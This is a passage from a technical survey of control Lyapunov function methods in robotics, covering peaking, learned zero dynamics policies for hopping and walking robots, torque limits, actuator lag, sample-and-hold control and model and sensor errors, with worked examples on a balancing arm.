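Peaking also appears in certificates for legged robots. These robots need V to fall substantially within one step, so designers use a family of functions with a parameter ε, called rapidly exponentially stabilising CLFs. *A Layered Control Perspective on Legged Locomotion* (Esteban, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which V falls at a rate of c₃/ε and lies between c₁ and c₂/ε² times the squared distance to the surface. Converting from V to distance as before, the distance can grow by a factor of up to √(c₂/c₁)/ε before it shrinks. Halving ε doubles both the guaranteed rate and the excursion that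 the bound allows.

Slowing the controller down does not always help. Sepulchre, in *Slow peaking and low-gain designs for global stabilization of nonlinear systems*, analyses plants where smaller commands also produce smaller disturbances. Even in these plants, peaking can prevent gentler control from working from a larger set of starting states. Some cascades avoid the problem because of how their parts are connected. Kokotovic and Sussmann (1989), in *A Positive Real Condition*, obtain global stabilisation when the linear part drives the nonlinear part through an output that feedback can make positive real. This roughly means that the linear part cannot give out more energy than it takes in.

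### Choosing a surface with stable zero dynamics

Unstable zero dynamics do not mean that a plant is beyond control. The first plant in the two-variable example is dη/dt = u and dz/dt = 0.5z + η under the policy u = −2η, and its trouble comes from the target η = 0. Suppose the designer aims for η = −z instead. On this surface dz/dt = 0.5z − z = −0.5z, which is stable. The new tracking error is e = η + z, and the policy u = −3η − 2.5z gives

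de/dt = −2e and dz/dt = −0.5z + e.

These are the equations of the second plant with e in place of η. Starting from η = 0.1 and z = 0, z again peaks at 0.03 and returns to zero, and V = σe² + z² with σ > 1/4 certifies the full state. The motor moves η away from zero to steer z.

Compton and colleagues call such a rule a zero dynamics policy. It maps z, the variables that the motors cannot drive directly, to target values ψ(z) for the variables they can. In the example, ψ(z) = −z. Roboticists had used such rules long before. For example, the Raibert heuristic for hopping robots sets the foot's position from the body's motion. In control theory, Hu (1996) used invariant surfaces to stabilise plants with unstable zero dynamics in *An Invariant Manifold Approach to Nonlinear Feedback Stabilization on Compacta*.

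Compton and colleagues prove that every locally controllable plant of the kind they study has a suitable surface near the target, and show how to construct it. They linearise the plant, choose a linear controller that gives the closed loop distinct negative real eigenvalues, and use some of the eigenvectors to span the surface. In the example, the policy u = −3η − 2.5z gives the eigenvalues −2 and −0.5, and the eigenvector for −0.5 lies along η = −z.

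Farther from the target, they train a neural network to represent ψ. The training program draws a random z, places the plant on the candidate surface at η = ψ(z), and computes the command an optimal controller for the full plant would give there. The loss measures how strongly this command would move the state off the surface. If the loss is zero everywhere, the surface is invariant under the optimal controller. They also prove that, for a quadratic cost and a bounded state space, the optimal controller is exponentially stable, so the zero dynamics are stable too. The program samples only z, not the full state, which saves a great deal of computation. But the guarantee requires zero loss at every z in the region, not just a small average loss over the samples.

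### A hopping robot and a biped

ARCHER is a one-legged hopping robot that controls its orientation with three flywheels. In flight its motors can turn the body but cannot push it sideways, so it travels by choosing its landing angle. In *Robust Agility via Learned Zero Dynamics Policies*, Csomay-Shanklin, Compton and colleagues (2024) trained a network that maps the body's position and velocity to a target orientation. Because each landing changes the velocities abruptly, they model the motion with one time step per hop and prove a discrete-time version of the composite theorem.

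A landing can increase the tracking error, so the flight phase has to reduce it by more. Suppose each landing triples the error and the controller then shrinks it as e^(−2t). For the error to fall from one hop to the next, each flight must last longer than (ln 3)/2 ≈ 0.55 units of time. With flights of 0.5, the squared error falls at the full certified rate throughout each flight, yet the error grows by 10% per hop. The proof for ARCHER assumes a minimum time between impacts and uses a controller that reduces the error fast enough to outweigh the increase at landing.

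The researchers logged over 3,000 stable hops. The robot hopped on a treadmill, climbed 1.5-inch steps, went down a 20-degree ramp, crossed narrow beams and recovered from pushes. This is good evidence that the learned surface works on a real machine, but the count of stable hops does not give a failure rate. The robot also used a different controller from the one in the proof. The proof uses a rapidly exponentially stabilising CLF to track a planned trajectory, whereas the robot used a proportional-derivative (PD) controller. Training also assumed perfect tracking of the target orientation. The researchers report that the measured tracking error shrank exponentially in flight to a small neighbourhood of zero.

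*Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control*, a Caltech doctoral thesis (Jimenez Rodriguez, 2026), brings this work together with an earlier project on a walking robot, first published in 2022. The robot, AMBER-3M, is a planar biped with point feet and motors at its hips and knees. Its state has ten dimensions, and its zero dynamics have two. A network maps these two variables to target angles for the four motorised joints. Instead of a reward, the training uses control barrier functions that describe acceptable walking through limits on the torso angle, the clearance of the swinging foot and the state after each footfall.

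The policy walked stably in simulation but stumbled and fell on the physical robot. The team used data from the robot to learn a correction to the model of the zero dynamics, and retrained the policy. The second policy walked without assistance but could not cope with different walking speeds. The third, trained after another round of data collection, handled them. The first failure shows that stability on the surface of a simulated robot does not carry over to a real robot whose zero dynamics differ.

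The thesis also gives a composite theorem for safety. Let h be a barrier function that is positive at safe values of z when the tracking error η is zero. With a tracking error, the certified states are those with h(z) ≥ σV(η), so a larger error leaves a smaller safe range for z. The barrier condition on the surface must also hold with some margin. This theorem does not cover footfalls. Jimenez Rodriguez also states that the stability theorems assume exact models and perfect knowledge of the state.

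### Surfaces for walking

A robot that walks with a repeating gait has a periodic orbit as its target, and each footfall must return the state to the chosen surface. *Chasing Stability* (2025), which trains a humanoid to run, writes this requirement as

Δ(Z ∩ S) ⊂ Z,

where Z is the surface, S is the set of states at which a foot strikes the ground, and Δ maps the state just before the impact to the state just after it. Designers traditionally find such gaits by lengthy offline optimisation. ARCHER's surface does not meet the requirement, and its controller has to bring the state back during each flight.

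Esteban and colleagues build the surface from a simple model instead of learning it or optimising it offline. They model the robot as a point mass at constant height, balanced on its stance foot, with each step's length set to reach a commanded speed. The surface translates the model's steps into target joint angles for a five-link biped. They then compare how the simple model and the robot's zero dynamics change from one footfall to the next, and treat the difference as a disturbance. The full robot's gait is input-to-state stable if the model's gait is exponentially stable, a state on the surface stays there through each impact, the model and robot share a gait to compare, and the difference is small enough.

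The theorem does not give the size of the difference for a particular robot. Esteban and colleagues say the difference is hard to characterise in general, and they support their choice of model with a simulation of the biped walking at 1 metre per second with steps of 0.3 seconds. The simulation uses PD control instead of the CLF that the theorem requires.

*HALO* (2026) learns the reduced state itself, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses the robot's state into fewer numbers. It also learns how these numbers change over time and a region of attraction for them. This region holds for the robot only if any part of the state lost in the compression also stays under control.

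Olkin and colleagues' theorem on CLF-guided training requires V to be at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance in the full state, which excludes a V built only from tracking errors. They checked the resulting bounds numerically on the double integrator and the cart-pole. In their humanoid experiment, V measured the distance to a walking trajectory, and the robot went from standing still to a steady gait. They leave the stability of such gaits, which involve impacts, to future work, so the humanoid result is experimental evidence rather than an application of the theorem.

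### Results on a slice of the state space

A certificate can depend on every variable even when the evidence for it comes from only a small part of the state space. A state with four or more dimensions is hard to plot, so publications often show a slice in which all but two variables are fixed. Compton and colleagues use such a slice to compare their zero dynamics policy with LQR on the cart-pole. In their plot, the policy has a larger region of attraction than LQR when the cart starts at rest at its target position, but the plot doesn't include starts with a moving cart.

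Convergence from every state on several slices does not guarantee convergence from the states between them. In the peaking example with k = 10, z converges from every starting value if the mass starts at rest on its target, and the mass converges from every position and velocity if z starts at 0. But z escapes to infinity when the mass starts at rest at η₁ = 1 and z starts at 1.5.

A simulation that starts on a slice follows the full state wherever it goes, so its result is valid for that starting state. Checking the decrease condition only at states on the slice is weaker, and does not prove stability even for runs that start there. A tilting pole makes the controller move the cart, so a run normally leaves the slice at once and enters states where nobody has checked the condition.

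### Variables the model leaves out

The variable z in the examples is in the model, so a designer can compute the zero dynamics and see that they are unstable. If the model omits a variable, no calculation with the model reveals the problem, and a proof that covers the model's entire state still covers only part of the machine's state.

Motor temperature is one such variable. Suppose the arm in the running example holds a target tilt of 0.3, which takes a steady torque of 0.3, and its motor can produce a torque of 1 for a short time but only 0.25 continuously. With V = (x − 0.3)², V stays at zero once the arm reaches its target, even as the motor heats up. When the motor drive reduces the torque to 0.25 to protect the windings, the torque no longer balances gravity and the tilt follows dx/dt = x − 0.25. It reaches 1 radian 2.7 units of time later. This can happen even if the temperature is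 stable, because it can settle at a value too high for the motor.

Other omitted variables cause different problems. A flexible joint lets the limb's angle differ from the motor's, so the limb can oscillate while the motor is exactly on target. A battery's voltage falls during use, which lowers the motors' top speed. The lag between a command and the motor's torque is also a hidden state. An object in a gripper adds its own position to the state, and the object can slide out while every joint error is zero. Jimenez Rodriguez suggests treating an object's position and orientation as the unactuated variables of a zero dynamics policy, but leaves this application to future work.

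### Checking what a claim covers

One can find out how much of the machine a stability claim covers by listing the full state, including physical variables outside the model, and marking each variable that V limits. V limits a variable only if a large value of that variable always makes V large. For example, V = (η + z)² contains both η and z but limits neither, because η = 100 and z = −100 give V = 0. Adding z² to V limits both.

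Each unmarked variable needs separate evidence, such as a proof that the zero dynamics are stable, or a sensor with a limit that stops the machine. For ARCHER, with V built from the orientation error alone, the list looks like this:

| Variable | Does V limit it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation error and its rate of change | Yes | Measured tracking errors in flight |
| Horizontal position and velocity | No | Composite theorem, if the learned surface is invariant and its zero dynamics are stable; hopping tests |
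| Height and vertical speed | No | Treated as a separate, self-sustaining hopping motion; hopping tests |
| Flywheel speeds | No | A separate control law slows the wheels during ground contact; measured speeds |
| Motor temperature and battery voltage | No | None beyond the hopping tests |

A variable outside V, such as flywheel speed, can undermine the certificate for the variables inside it. Turning the body in flight speeds up the wheels, and a motor has less torque available at high speed. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues added the braking on the ground because the wheels could otherwise eventually spin too fast for the motors to deliver the torque needed to correct the robot's orientation.

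## Actuator limits, actuator lag and sampling

The torque shortfall in ARCHER's flywheels is one case of a general problem. A filter computes dV/dt from the commanded torque, but the plant responds to the torque the motor delivers. The two differ when the command exceeds the motor's limit or the torque takes time to build up. Even if the motor delivers exactly the commanded torque, that torque can become wrong if the computer holds it while the plant's state changes. For the arm with V = x² and u = −2x, we can calculate how much of each error the loop tolerates.

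### Torque limits

For the undisturbed arm, the decrease condition requires an opposing torque of at least (1 + α/2)|x|. The motor supplies at most 1, so an allowed command exists only where

|x| ≤ 1/(1 + α/2).

For α = 2, this means tilts up to 0.5. Lowering α, which allows a slower decrease, extends the range to 0.67 for α = 1 and to 0.91 for α = 0.2. The range stays below 1 for every α > 0, because at a tilt of 1 full torque only just balances gravity. Under the worst push, the motor can bring the arm back only from tilts below 0.9.

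A filter with α = 2 therefore has no valid command at tilts between 0.5 and 0.9, although the motor can still return the arm to upright from there. A designer can give the filter a valid command over most of this range by requiring α = 2 near upright and a smaller α at larger tilts.

With several motors, each limited to |uᵢ| ≤ ūᵢ, the most they can subtract from dV/dt is the sum of the terms |bᵢ|ūᵢ. An allowed command exists exactly when

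a + αV ≤ |b₁|ū₁ + |b₂|ū₂ + …

Without actuator limits, the filter could fail only where b = 0, but with them it can also fail wherever the leverage is small or the required decrease is large.

The filter has to account for the actuator limits when it chooses the command, because clipping the command afterwards can break the condition even when a command within the limits would satisfy it. Suppose two motors have b = (2, 1) and limits of ±1, the policy outputs (0, 0), and the condition is 2u₁ + u₂ ≤ −2.8. The closed formula gives (−1.12, −0.56). Clipping changes this to (−1, −0.56), which violates the condition because 2u₁ + u₂ is then −2.56. A quadratic program that includes the limits would find (−1, −0.8), which satisfies the condition.

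### When no allowed command passes

At a tilt of 0.7, the condition with α = 2 requires a torque of −1.4, which exceeds the motor's limit. A quadratic program that includes this limit has no solution, so the software needs a fallback. If it sends zero torque, the arm falls. Repeating the last command may or may not work. Full torque is the right choice here because V then decreases at a rate of 0.42, which is less than the required 0.98 but enough to bring the arm back.

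The common remedy is a slack variable, the penalised relaxation δ that the spacecraft controller used:

minimise (u − u₀)² + ρδ², subject to dV/dt ≤ −αV + δ and |u| ≤ 1.

This program always has a solution. *Torque Saturation in Bipedal Robotic Walking* (2013) is an early paper that treats torque limits within CLF-based quadratic programs. *Control Lyapunov Functions for Compliant Hybrid Zero Dynamic Walking* (2021) adds δ with a large weight ρ so that the program can also respect torque limits, friction and contact forces.

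The program can use the slack even at states where an allowed command would satisfy the original condition. Suppose the arm's policy always outputs zero. At tilts up to 0.5, the program then returns

u = −2x · 4ρx²/(1 + 4ρx²),

which is always weaker than the required −2x. V falls only if |x| > 1/(2√ρ). With ρ = 100, an arm that starts almost upright tips over to a tilt of 0.05 and stays there. With ρ = 1, it tips to 0.5. The original filter would have brought it upright in both cases. The decrease of V has become a preference that the program weighs against staying close to the policy.

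A penalty proportional to δ works better than one proportional to δ². For the policy that outputs zero, any weight above 2 makes the program use the slack only when no allowed command passes. But no penalty helps when the tilt exceeds 1. At 1.2, the program returns a success status and commands full torque, but V still rises at a rate of 0.48 and the arm falls.

A guarantee with slack needs a bound on δ. If δ never exceeds some value δ̄ in the certified region, V still falls to about δ̄/α, by the comparison lemma. A designer has to prove such a bound in advance, because a log of small δ values covers only the states the machine has visited.

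Another approach is to adjust V instead of the command during the run. *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function* (Osinenko, 2026) gives V adjustable parameters and counts their change as part of dV/dt, so a suitable change in them can offset the increase in V when the state moves the wrong way. But the parameters have limits too, so the program may be unable to make V fall even if the family of functions includes a good V. Osinenko shows this with the equation of the undisturbed arm, without a torque limit. Let V = θx² and u = −2θx, with θ between 0.1 and 1. With θ fixed at 0.75, the command stabilises the arm. At θ = 0.1 the command is too weak, so x² grows, and V could fall only if θ decreased, but θ is already at its lower limit.

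### Torque that arrives late

A motor's torque takes time to follow a command. A common model is

T·dτ/dt = u − τ,

where τ is the delivered torque and T is a time constant. After a sudden change in the command, the torque covers about 63% of the difference within a time T. The undisturbed arm now obeys dx/dt = x + τ, and under u = −2x this gives

d²x/dt² + (1/T − 1)·dx/dt + (1/T)·x = 0.

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction coefficient 1/T − 1. The friction is positive for T < 1, so the arm comes to rest upright, and negative for T > 1, so the arm swings further and further. With T = 1.5, the swing doubles about every four units of time. Every command still passes the check, because the filter computes it as if the torque equaled the command.

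Raising the gain cannot stabilize the loop when T > 1, because u = −(1 + K)x changes the last coefficient to K/T but leaves the friction the same. Even when T is small enough for the loop to be stable, V can rise for a while. For example, if the arm starts at a tilt of 0.4 with zero torque, gravity tips it further until the torque has built up.

The torque is a state variable that the filter's model leaves out. With the lag included, dV/dt = 2x² + 2xτ, which does not contain the command at all, so V = x² is no longer a CLF. A function of both variables is V = x² + (τ + 2x)². Under the law

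u = τ − T(4x + 3τ),

it falls at a rate of at least V for every T, as long as the command stays within the motor's limit. The controller then has to measure or estimate the torque, for instance from the motor current. It also has to command more. For T = 1.5 the law is u = −6x − 3.5τ, which reaches the limit at a tilt of 0.17 when the torque starts at zero.

Lag also shrinks the range of tilts from which any controller can recover the arm. If the torque starts at zero and nothing disturbs the arm, even commanding full torque immediately recovers it only from tilts below 1/(1 + T). This limit is 0.91 for T = 0.1 and 0.4 for T = 1.5, compared with 1 for a motor without lag.

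### Commands held between samples

A digital controller measures the state, computes a command and holds it constant until the next sample. Engineers call this sample-and-hold. If the arm's tilt at a sample is xₖ, then during the hold it obeys dx/dt = x − 2xₖ. Its tilt at a time t into the hold is (2 − eᵗ)xₖ, and at the end of a hold of length h,

xₖ₊₁ = (2 − eʰ)xₖ.

The arm reaches upright after ln 2 ≈ 0.69 units of time. If the hold lasts longer, the outdated command pushes the arm past upright. If h exceeds ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the arm ends each hold further from upright than it began, even though every command satisfied the inequality when the filter checked it.

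A disturbance adds at most 0.1(eʰ − 1) to the tilt during each hold. Summing these contributions gives a worst-case bound on the tilt, here without the torque limit:

| Hold length h | xₖ₊₁/xₖ without disturbance | Worst-case tilt for pushes up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | −0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | −0.72 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | −1.32 | no bound |

Holding the command does not raise the worst-case bound for h up to ln 2, but the bound rises quickly after that. At h = 1 the undisturbed arm still converges, but the worst-case tilt of 0.61 lies outside the region where the motor can satisfy the condition with α = 2. The torque limit reduces the tilt to 0.53, because the overshoot comes from too much torque, but this is still outside the region.

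Sampling affects a control law with a jump even when h is short. In continuous time, u = −2x − 0.2·sign(x) brings the arm exactly upright. With h = 0.1, the extra torque of 0.2 carries a nearly upright arm about 0.02 past upright before the controller can reverse it, so the arm keeps switching sides within 0.02 of upright. With h = 0.01, it stays within 0.002.

### What sample-and-hold theorems guarantee

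The shopping cart that cannot slide sideways needs a feedback law with jumps if the law depends only on the cart's state. The usual theory of differential equations may not define the motion under such a law. *Asymptotic controllability implies feedback stabilization* (Clarke, Ledyaev and colleagues, 1997) proves that every asymptotically controllable plant, including the cart, can be stabilised by some feedback law, possibly with jumps. A plant is asymptotically controllable if suitable commands can steer it to the target from every state, without a large detour when it starts nearby. The law in the proof comes from a smoothed version of a CLF and drives the state into smaller and smaller neighbourhoods of the target.

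The theorem defines the motion through sample-and-hold, so it describes something a computer can do. Malisoff's *Global Stabilization for Systems Evolving on Manifolds* (2004) extended the theorem to curved state spaces, such as those with angles, and to actuator errors.

For a fixed sampling period, the general guarantee is practical stability. Suppose that, outside a small ball around the target, a fresh command makes V fall at a rate of at least w. During a hold of length h, the state moves a distance of at most a constant times h, and the command becomes outdated by a corresponding amount. V therefore changes over the hold by at most

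−wh + Ch²,

where C depends on how fast the plant can move and how quickly its equations vary with the state. If h ≤ w/(2C), V falls by at least wh/2. Closer to the target w is usually smaller, so a smaller ball requires a shorter hold. Smooth loops such as the arm under u = −2x can do better and converge exactly, because their sampling error also shrinks near the target.

*Practical sample-and-hold stabilization of nonlinear systems under approximate optimizers* (Osinenko, Beckenbach and Streif, 2018) also accounts for numerical solver errors. Its controller handles a V with kinks by solving two optimisation problems at each sample. The first finds a point that balances a low V against distance from the current state. The second chooses a command using the direction from that point to the current state. The proof allows the first solver an error of at most wh/20, because V falls by only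 about wh during one hold. Halving the hold time therefore halves the permitted error, so an engineer who samples faster without tightening the solver's tolerance can lose the guarantee.

The test used a simplified model of a three-wheeled robot, with each command held for 0.005 units of time. The solver's accuracy strongly affected how close the state settled to the target. Even at a high accuracy of 10⁻⁸, the commands kept switching rapidly.

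Random disturbances set another limit. Osinenko and Yaremenko (2021), in *On stochastic stabilization of sampled systems*, prove that a policy that brings the average distance from the target below a level set by the noise still does so under sample-and-hold, if the holds are short enough and the plant and V meet some growth conditions. Faster sampling cannot lower that level. They also note that V cannot be guaranteed to decrease at all times between samples.

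### Checking the end of the hold

The filter can account for sampling by checking where V will be when the hold ends. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2021), in *Sampled-Data Stabilization with Control Lyapunov Functions via Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programs*, predict the next state with Euler's method, which extends the current rate of change over the whole hold:

x_next = x + h(f(x) + g(x)u).

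They require V to be lower at this predicted state than at the current one by an amount proportional to h. With a quadratic V, the condition is quadratic in u instead of linear. The program finds the smallest command that satisfies the condition.

For the arm, one version of the condition is (x + h(x + u))² ≤ (1 − h)x². With h = 0.2, this accepts opposing torques between 1.53|x| and 10.5|x|. The ordinary check has only a lower limit, so it also accepts u = −20x, which would multiply the tilt by −3.2 over the hold.

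Taylor and colleagues proved practical stability for short enough holds, provided feedback can make the certified part of the plant linear and the zero dynamics are exponentially stable. They also simulated a plant with two variables that behave like an inverted pendulum and a third that the motor does not drive directly. The sampled version of the CLF program stabilised this plant with holds of 0.2 time units, but the ordinary version did not.

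When a filter follows an arbitrary policy, Euler's prediction can let through commands that raise V. The command u = −10.4x passes the arm's condition at h = 0.2, with a predicted tilt of −0.88x. The true tilt at the end of the hold is −1.08x, so V rises by 17%. Shorter holds do not remove the problem, because the largest torque the condition allows grows roughly as 1/h. The theorem avoids the problem because its controller chooses the smallest command that passes, which stays bounded as h shrinks. A filter that chooses the command closest to the policy's output needs a separate bound on its commands or a better prediction.

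Osinenko's method from October 2026 uses the exact end of the hold. If x is the state at the start, y the state at the end and w the required rate of decrease, V must fall by at least

(h/2)(w(x) + w(y)),

plus an optional margin. A program satisfies this condition by adjusting the parameters of V, while a formula based on V sets the command. If the prediction is exact and the program always finds a solution, the states at the sampling instants converge to the target. Convergence between samples requires a further proof that the motion during each hold also shrinks.

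The program also keeps the ordinary condition on dV/dt, which can conflict with the condition on decay over the whole hold. For the arm with a fixed V = x² and h = 1.2, achieving the rate α = 2 over the whole hold requires an opposing torque between 1.30|x| and 1.56|x|. The ordinary condition requires at least 2|x|, so no command satisfies both.

Osinenko tested the method on a simulated cart-pole with a force limit of 12 newtons, including starts with the pole hanging down. With each command held for 2 milliseconds, the controller brought the pole upright and passed every decrease check from all 600 starting states. A variant that held each command for 4 milliseconds also settled from all 300 starts, but in one run V violated the end-of-hold condition twice, by amounts much larger than rounding error. The variant also used a different penalty on the command, so the longer hold may not be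 the only cause.

The proof covers much less than the simulations. Exact arithmetic certifies a region with a radius of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which Osinenko calls extremely conservative. The model has no actuator lag, measurement noise or parameter errors. It also assumes instant computation, but in a separate timing test the program typically missed about 0.7% of its 2-millisecond deadlines, and the slowest update took 4.9 milliseconds. On a real machine, a late update would mean holding the previous control input for longer.

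### Building the limits into the design

A designer can restrict the policy during training so that its commands stay stable and feasible, instead of correcting them at run time. *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar and Prakash, 2025) does this for a Franka Research 3, a seven-joint arm. The controller makes the robot's hand behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to a moving reference point. The policy chooses the path and varies the stiffness K and the damping D along it.

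Varying the stiffness can destabilise the arm, because stiffening a stretched spring adds energy. Kumar and Prakash use an earlier stability condition that limits this. For one direction of motion and a virtual mass of 1, it requires

D ≥ γ and dK/dt + γ·dD/dt ≤ 2γK, for some constant γ > 0.

Kumar and Prakash set γ = 0.05, so with constant damping the stiffness may grow by at most 10% per second. The learning algorithm chooses quantities whose squares are the margins in the two inequalities, rather than choosing K and D directly. Since a square cannot be negative, every random variation the algorithm tries satisfies the condition. They call these quantities slack variables, but unlike δ they never permit a violation.

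A torque governor then scales the squared margins by a factor β between 0 and 1. The torque at each joint has the form τ₀ + βτ₁, so the governor can calculate the largest β that keeps all seven joints within their limits. A smaller β lowers the damping, but both inequalities still hold because the scaled margins cannot become negative. It does not necessarily lower the stiffness, because with constant damping, a smaller margin in the second inequality lets K grow faster. The governor works only if τ₀ alone is within the limits. This term includes the torques needed to counter gravity and accelerate along the path, which the governor cannot reduce.

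To test the governor, Kumar and Prakash halved the torque limits in software, from 87 to 43.5 newton-metres for the four larger joints and from 12 to 6 for the others. They ran five motions on the physical arm. The torque reached the reduced limits in three of the motions without the governor and in none with it. Tracking errors along each axis ranged from about 2 to 30 millimetres. The motors could still deliver their full torque, so the test shows that the governor keeps commands within a limit, but does not show how the arm behaves when a motor saturates.

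Kumar and Prakash also prove an ultimate bound on the tracking error under bounded model and sensor errors, but the proof requires larger margins than the stability condition does. Its requirements imply that K + γD, where K is the stiffness and D is the damping, falls throughout the motion. With γ = 0.05, the stiffness could rise by at most 1.5 newtons per metre, even if the damping fell from its initial 30 to zero. The learned policies increase the stiffness near an intermediate point on the path, and the bound does not cover increases above this limit. The stability condition applies only to motion without contact, although the main demonstration is a robot handing an object to a person.

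In *Learning Input-Constrained Funnel Controllers from State Trajectory Data*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) adjust the performance requirement to the actuator's limits before deployment. A funnel keeps each state variable between −ρ(t) and ρ(t), and these bounds usually narrow over time. Trakas and colleagues learn the funnel from recorded motions, without needing the commands that produced them. Their V grows without limit as the state approaches the funnel's edge, so the state stays inside as long as V remains finite.

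The program checks that V decreases under the clipped command, which the actuator can deliver, at recorded states near the edge of the funnel, allowing for bounded model errors. If the check fails and the program cannot find better gains, it makes the funnel narrow more slowly and tries again. Many earlier funnel methods instead widen the funnel during operation when the actuator saturates, which gives up the original requirement.

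Two theorems extend the check beyond the recorded states. One requires actuators strong enough that the command never reaches its limit. In the simulated example of liquid-level control in two connected tanks, the limits are 6 and 5. At the fastest funnel setting, one term of the requirement alone comes to 14, so the theorem would apply only with a slower funnel or stronger actuators.

The other theorem allows clipping but requires a recorded state close to every state near the edge. It also assumes that dV/dt changes at most in proportion to the distance between states, with a single constant L. This assumption cannot hold all the way to the edge if the controller pushes the state inward there, because dV/dt then goes to minus infinity. One would have to apply the argument to a layer that stops short of the edge.

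The simulation used 30 recorded motions and a plant whose parameters differed from the model's by 3% to 10%. From 20 new starting states, the levels stayed inside the funnel and the commands stayed within their limits.

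## Errors in the model and in the measurements

A filter computes dV/dt from a model of the plant and an estimate of its state, and an error in either can let V rise while the computed dV/dt is negative. The tank controller still kept its levels inside the funnel when the plant's parameters differed from the model's by up to 10%.

### How model error enters the decrease condition

Let w be the difference between the plant's true rate of change and the rate that the model predicts for the same state and command. By the chain rule,

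true dV/dt = computed dV/dt + ∇V·w ≤ computed dV/dt + |∇V||w|.

The error in dV/dt is therefore at most the length of the gradient times the size of the model error. For the arm with V = x², the gradient has length 2|x|, so an unmodelled push of up to 0.1 changes dV/dt by up to 0.2|x|. The required decrease for α = 2 is 2x². The change from the push can exceed this at tilts below 0.1, which is the ultimate bound derived earlier.

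A model error that vanishes at the target does less harm. Suppose the motor delivers only 80% of the commanded torque. Under u = −2x, the undisturbed arm follows dx/dt = −0.6x. It moves more slowly but still converges to upright, because the missing torque is proportional to a command that goes to zero. But holding a tilt of 0.3 requires a steady torque, and a fifth of that is missing too. With the feed-forward law from earlier, u = −0.3 − 2(x − 0.3), the arm settles at a tilt of 0.4.

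The weak motor causes an error in g, the term that multiplies the command. The resulting prediction error grows with the command, so the filter's prediction becomes less accurate as it increases the torque. With several motors, an error in g can also change b, the direction in which the filter corrects the command.

### Errors in the measured state

Now suppose the model is right apart from the push, but the angle sensor is off by n, with |n| ≤ 0.02. The policy computes u = −2(x + n), and the arm obeys

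dx/dt = −x − 2n + d.

The measurement error acts like an extra push of up to 0.04, which raises the ultimate bound from 0.1 to 0.14. For a general gain K, with u = −(1 + K)(x + n), the bound is 0.02 + 0.12/K. As with the constant sensor offset earlier, no gain brings the bound below the sensor's error of 0.02.

Measurement error can reverse the filter's correction when the arm is close to the target. If the true tilt is 0.01 and the sensor reads −0.01, the filter requires a torque of at least +0.02, which pushes the arm further over. Even if the policy had averaged several readings and commanded the correct −0.02, the filter would override it.

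Velocity estimates are often less accurate than position measurements. If a robot computes joint velocity from two angle readings taken 0.002 seconds apart, an error of 0.001 radians in each reading can cause a velocity error of up to 1 radian per second. Averaging over a longer time reduces this error but delays the velocity estimate.

Some variables that affect the motion have no sensor. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, study joint friction that depends on an internal variable, which is driven by the joint's motion and fades over time. Two arms with the same measured angles and velocities can have different friction because they moved differently a moment earlier. A model that uses only the current measurement cannot remove the resulting error in predicted friction, however much data its designers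 collect. Under stated regularity assumptions, Cirrincione and Fagiolini derive a lower limit on the tracking error of any controller that uses only the current measurement.

One learned controller reads a short window of recent motion and uses it to set the gains of a standard control law. On a simulated two-joint arm, its tracking error was 12 percentage points lower than a deeper network's when the friction's memory was short, and 19 points lower when the memory was about as long as the window. With a longer memory the advantage disappeared, and four of ten training runs diverged or produced a policy that ignored the payload.

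### What a safety margin costs

A designer who knows a limit δ on the model error can require a larger decrease than necessary:

computed dV/dt ≤ −αV − m.

If m is at least |∇V|δ, the true dV/dt is at most −αV. The simplest margin is a constant, the largest |∇V| in the region times δ. For the arm at tilts up to 0.5 this is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and at a positive tilt the condition becomes

u ≤ −2x − 0.05/x.

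The motor can satisfy this only between tilts of about 0.056 and 0.44. At larger tilts, the motor is too weak, as before. At smaller tilts, the second term dominates, and a tilt of 0.01 requires a torque of −5.02. At upright, no torque is enough. The gradient is zero there, so V stays momentarily constant under every command, but the condition requires it to fall at a rate of 0.1.

The filter then needs a fallback for use near the state it is meant to reach. Full torque against the tilt, the obvious choice, carries an almost upright arm about 0.1 past upright if the motor holds each command for 0.1 units of time. A steady push of 0.1 would have tilted the arm just as far without any margin.

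A margin that uses the gradient at the current state avoids the infeasibility. For the arm it is m = 0.2|x|, and the condition is u ≤ −2x − 0.1 at positive tilts and u ≥ −2x + 0.1 at negative ones. The motor can satisfy it at every tilt up to 0.45, including upright. But the required torque now jumps between −0.1 and +0.1 as the arm passes through upright, so this is a weaker version of the switching law discussed earlier. Under both, an ideal motor would bring the arm exactly upright, but one that holds each command for 0.1 units of time keeps switching, in this case within about 0.02 of upright. This rapid switching, called chatter, heats motors, wears gears and can make flexible parts vibrate.

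The jump disappears if the margin shrinks with the square of the gradient. For any c > 0,

|∇V|δ ≤ |∇V|²δ²/(4c) + c.

Using only the first term on the right as the margin leaves an error of at most c, so V falls to about c/α. For the arm with c = 0.005, the margin is 2x² and the condition at positive tilts is u ≤ −3x. In effect, this margin is a higher gain. The following table compares the options for α = 2, assuming an ideal motor and an exact sensor:

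| Margin m | Torque required at tilt x > 0 | Tilts at which the motor can supply it | Largest remaining tilt for pushes up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2x | up to 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | −2x − 0.05/x | 0.056 to 0.44 | 0.056 |
| 0.2\|x\| | −2x − 0.1 | up to 0.45 | 0 |
| 2x² | −3x | up to 0.33 | 0.05 |

Every margin reduces the range of tilts from which the filter can find a valid command. The last column also depends on a correct value of δ. If the push can reach 0.2 but the designer assumed 0.1, the margin 0.2|x| leaves a tilt of up to 0.1 instead of zero.

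### A robust stability theorem at its own target

Cirrincione and Fagiolini put a constant margin into the closed-form filter in their study of learned certificates for robot arms. Their starting point is the Slotine–Li controller, a classical law for robot arms that adjusts its estimates of masses and inertias as the arm moves. They add three learned parts:

- a function V(x) = xᵀP(x)x, in which a network computes the matrix P and a small added constant ε keeps it positive definite;
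- a policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that adds up to 10 newton-metres to each joint torque;
- a network that estimates the part of the motion missing from the arm's equations.

The filter corrects the summed torque u₀ to

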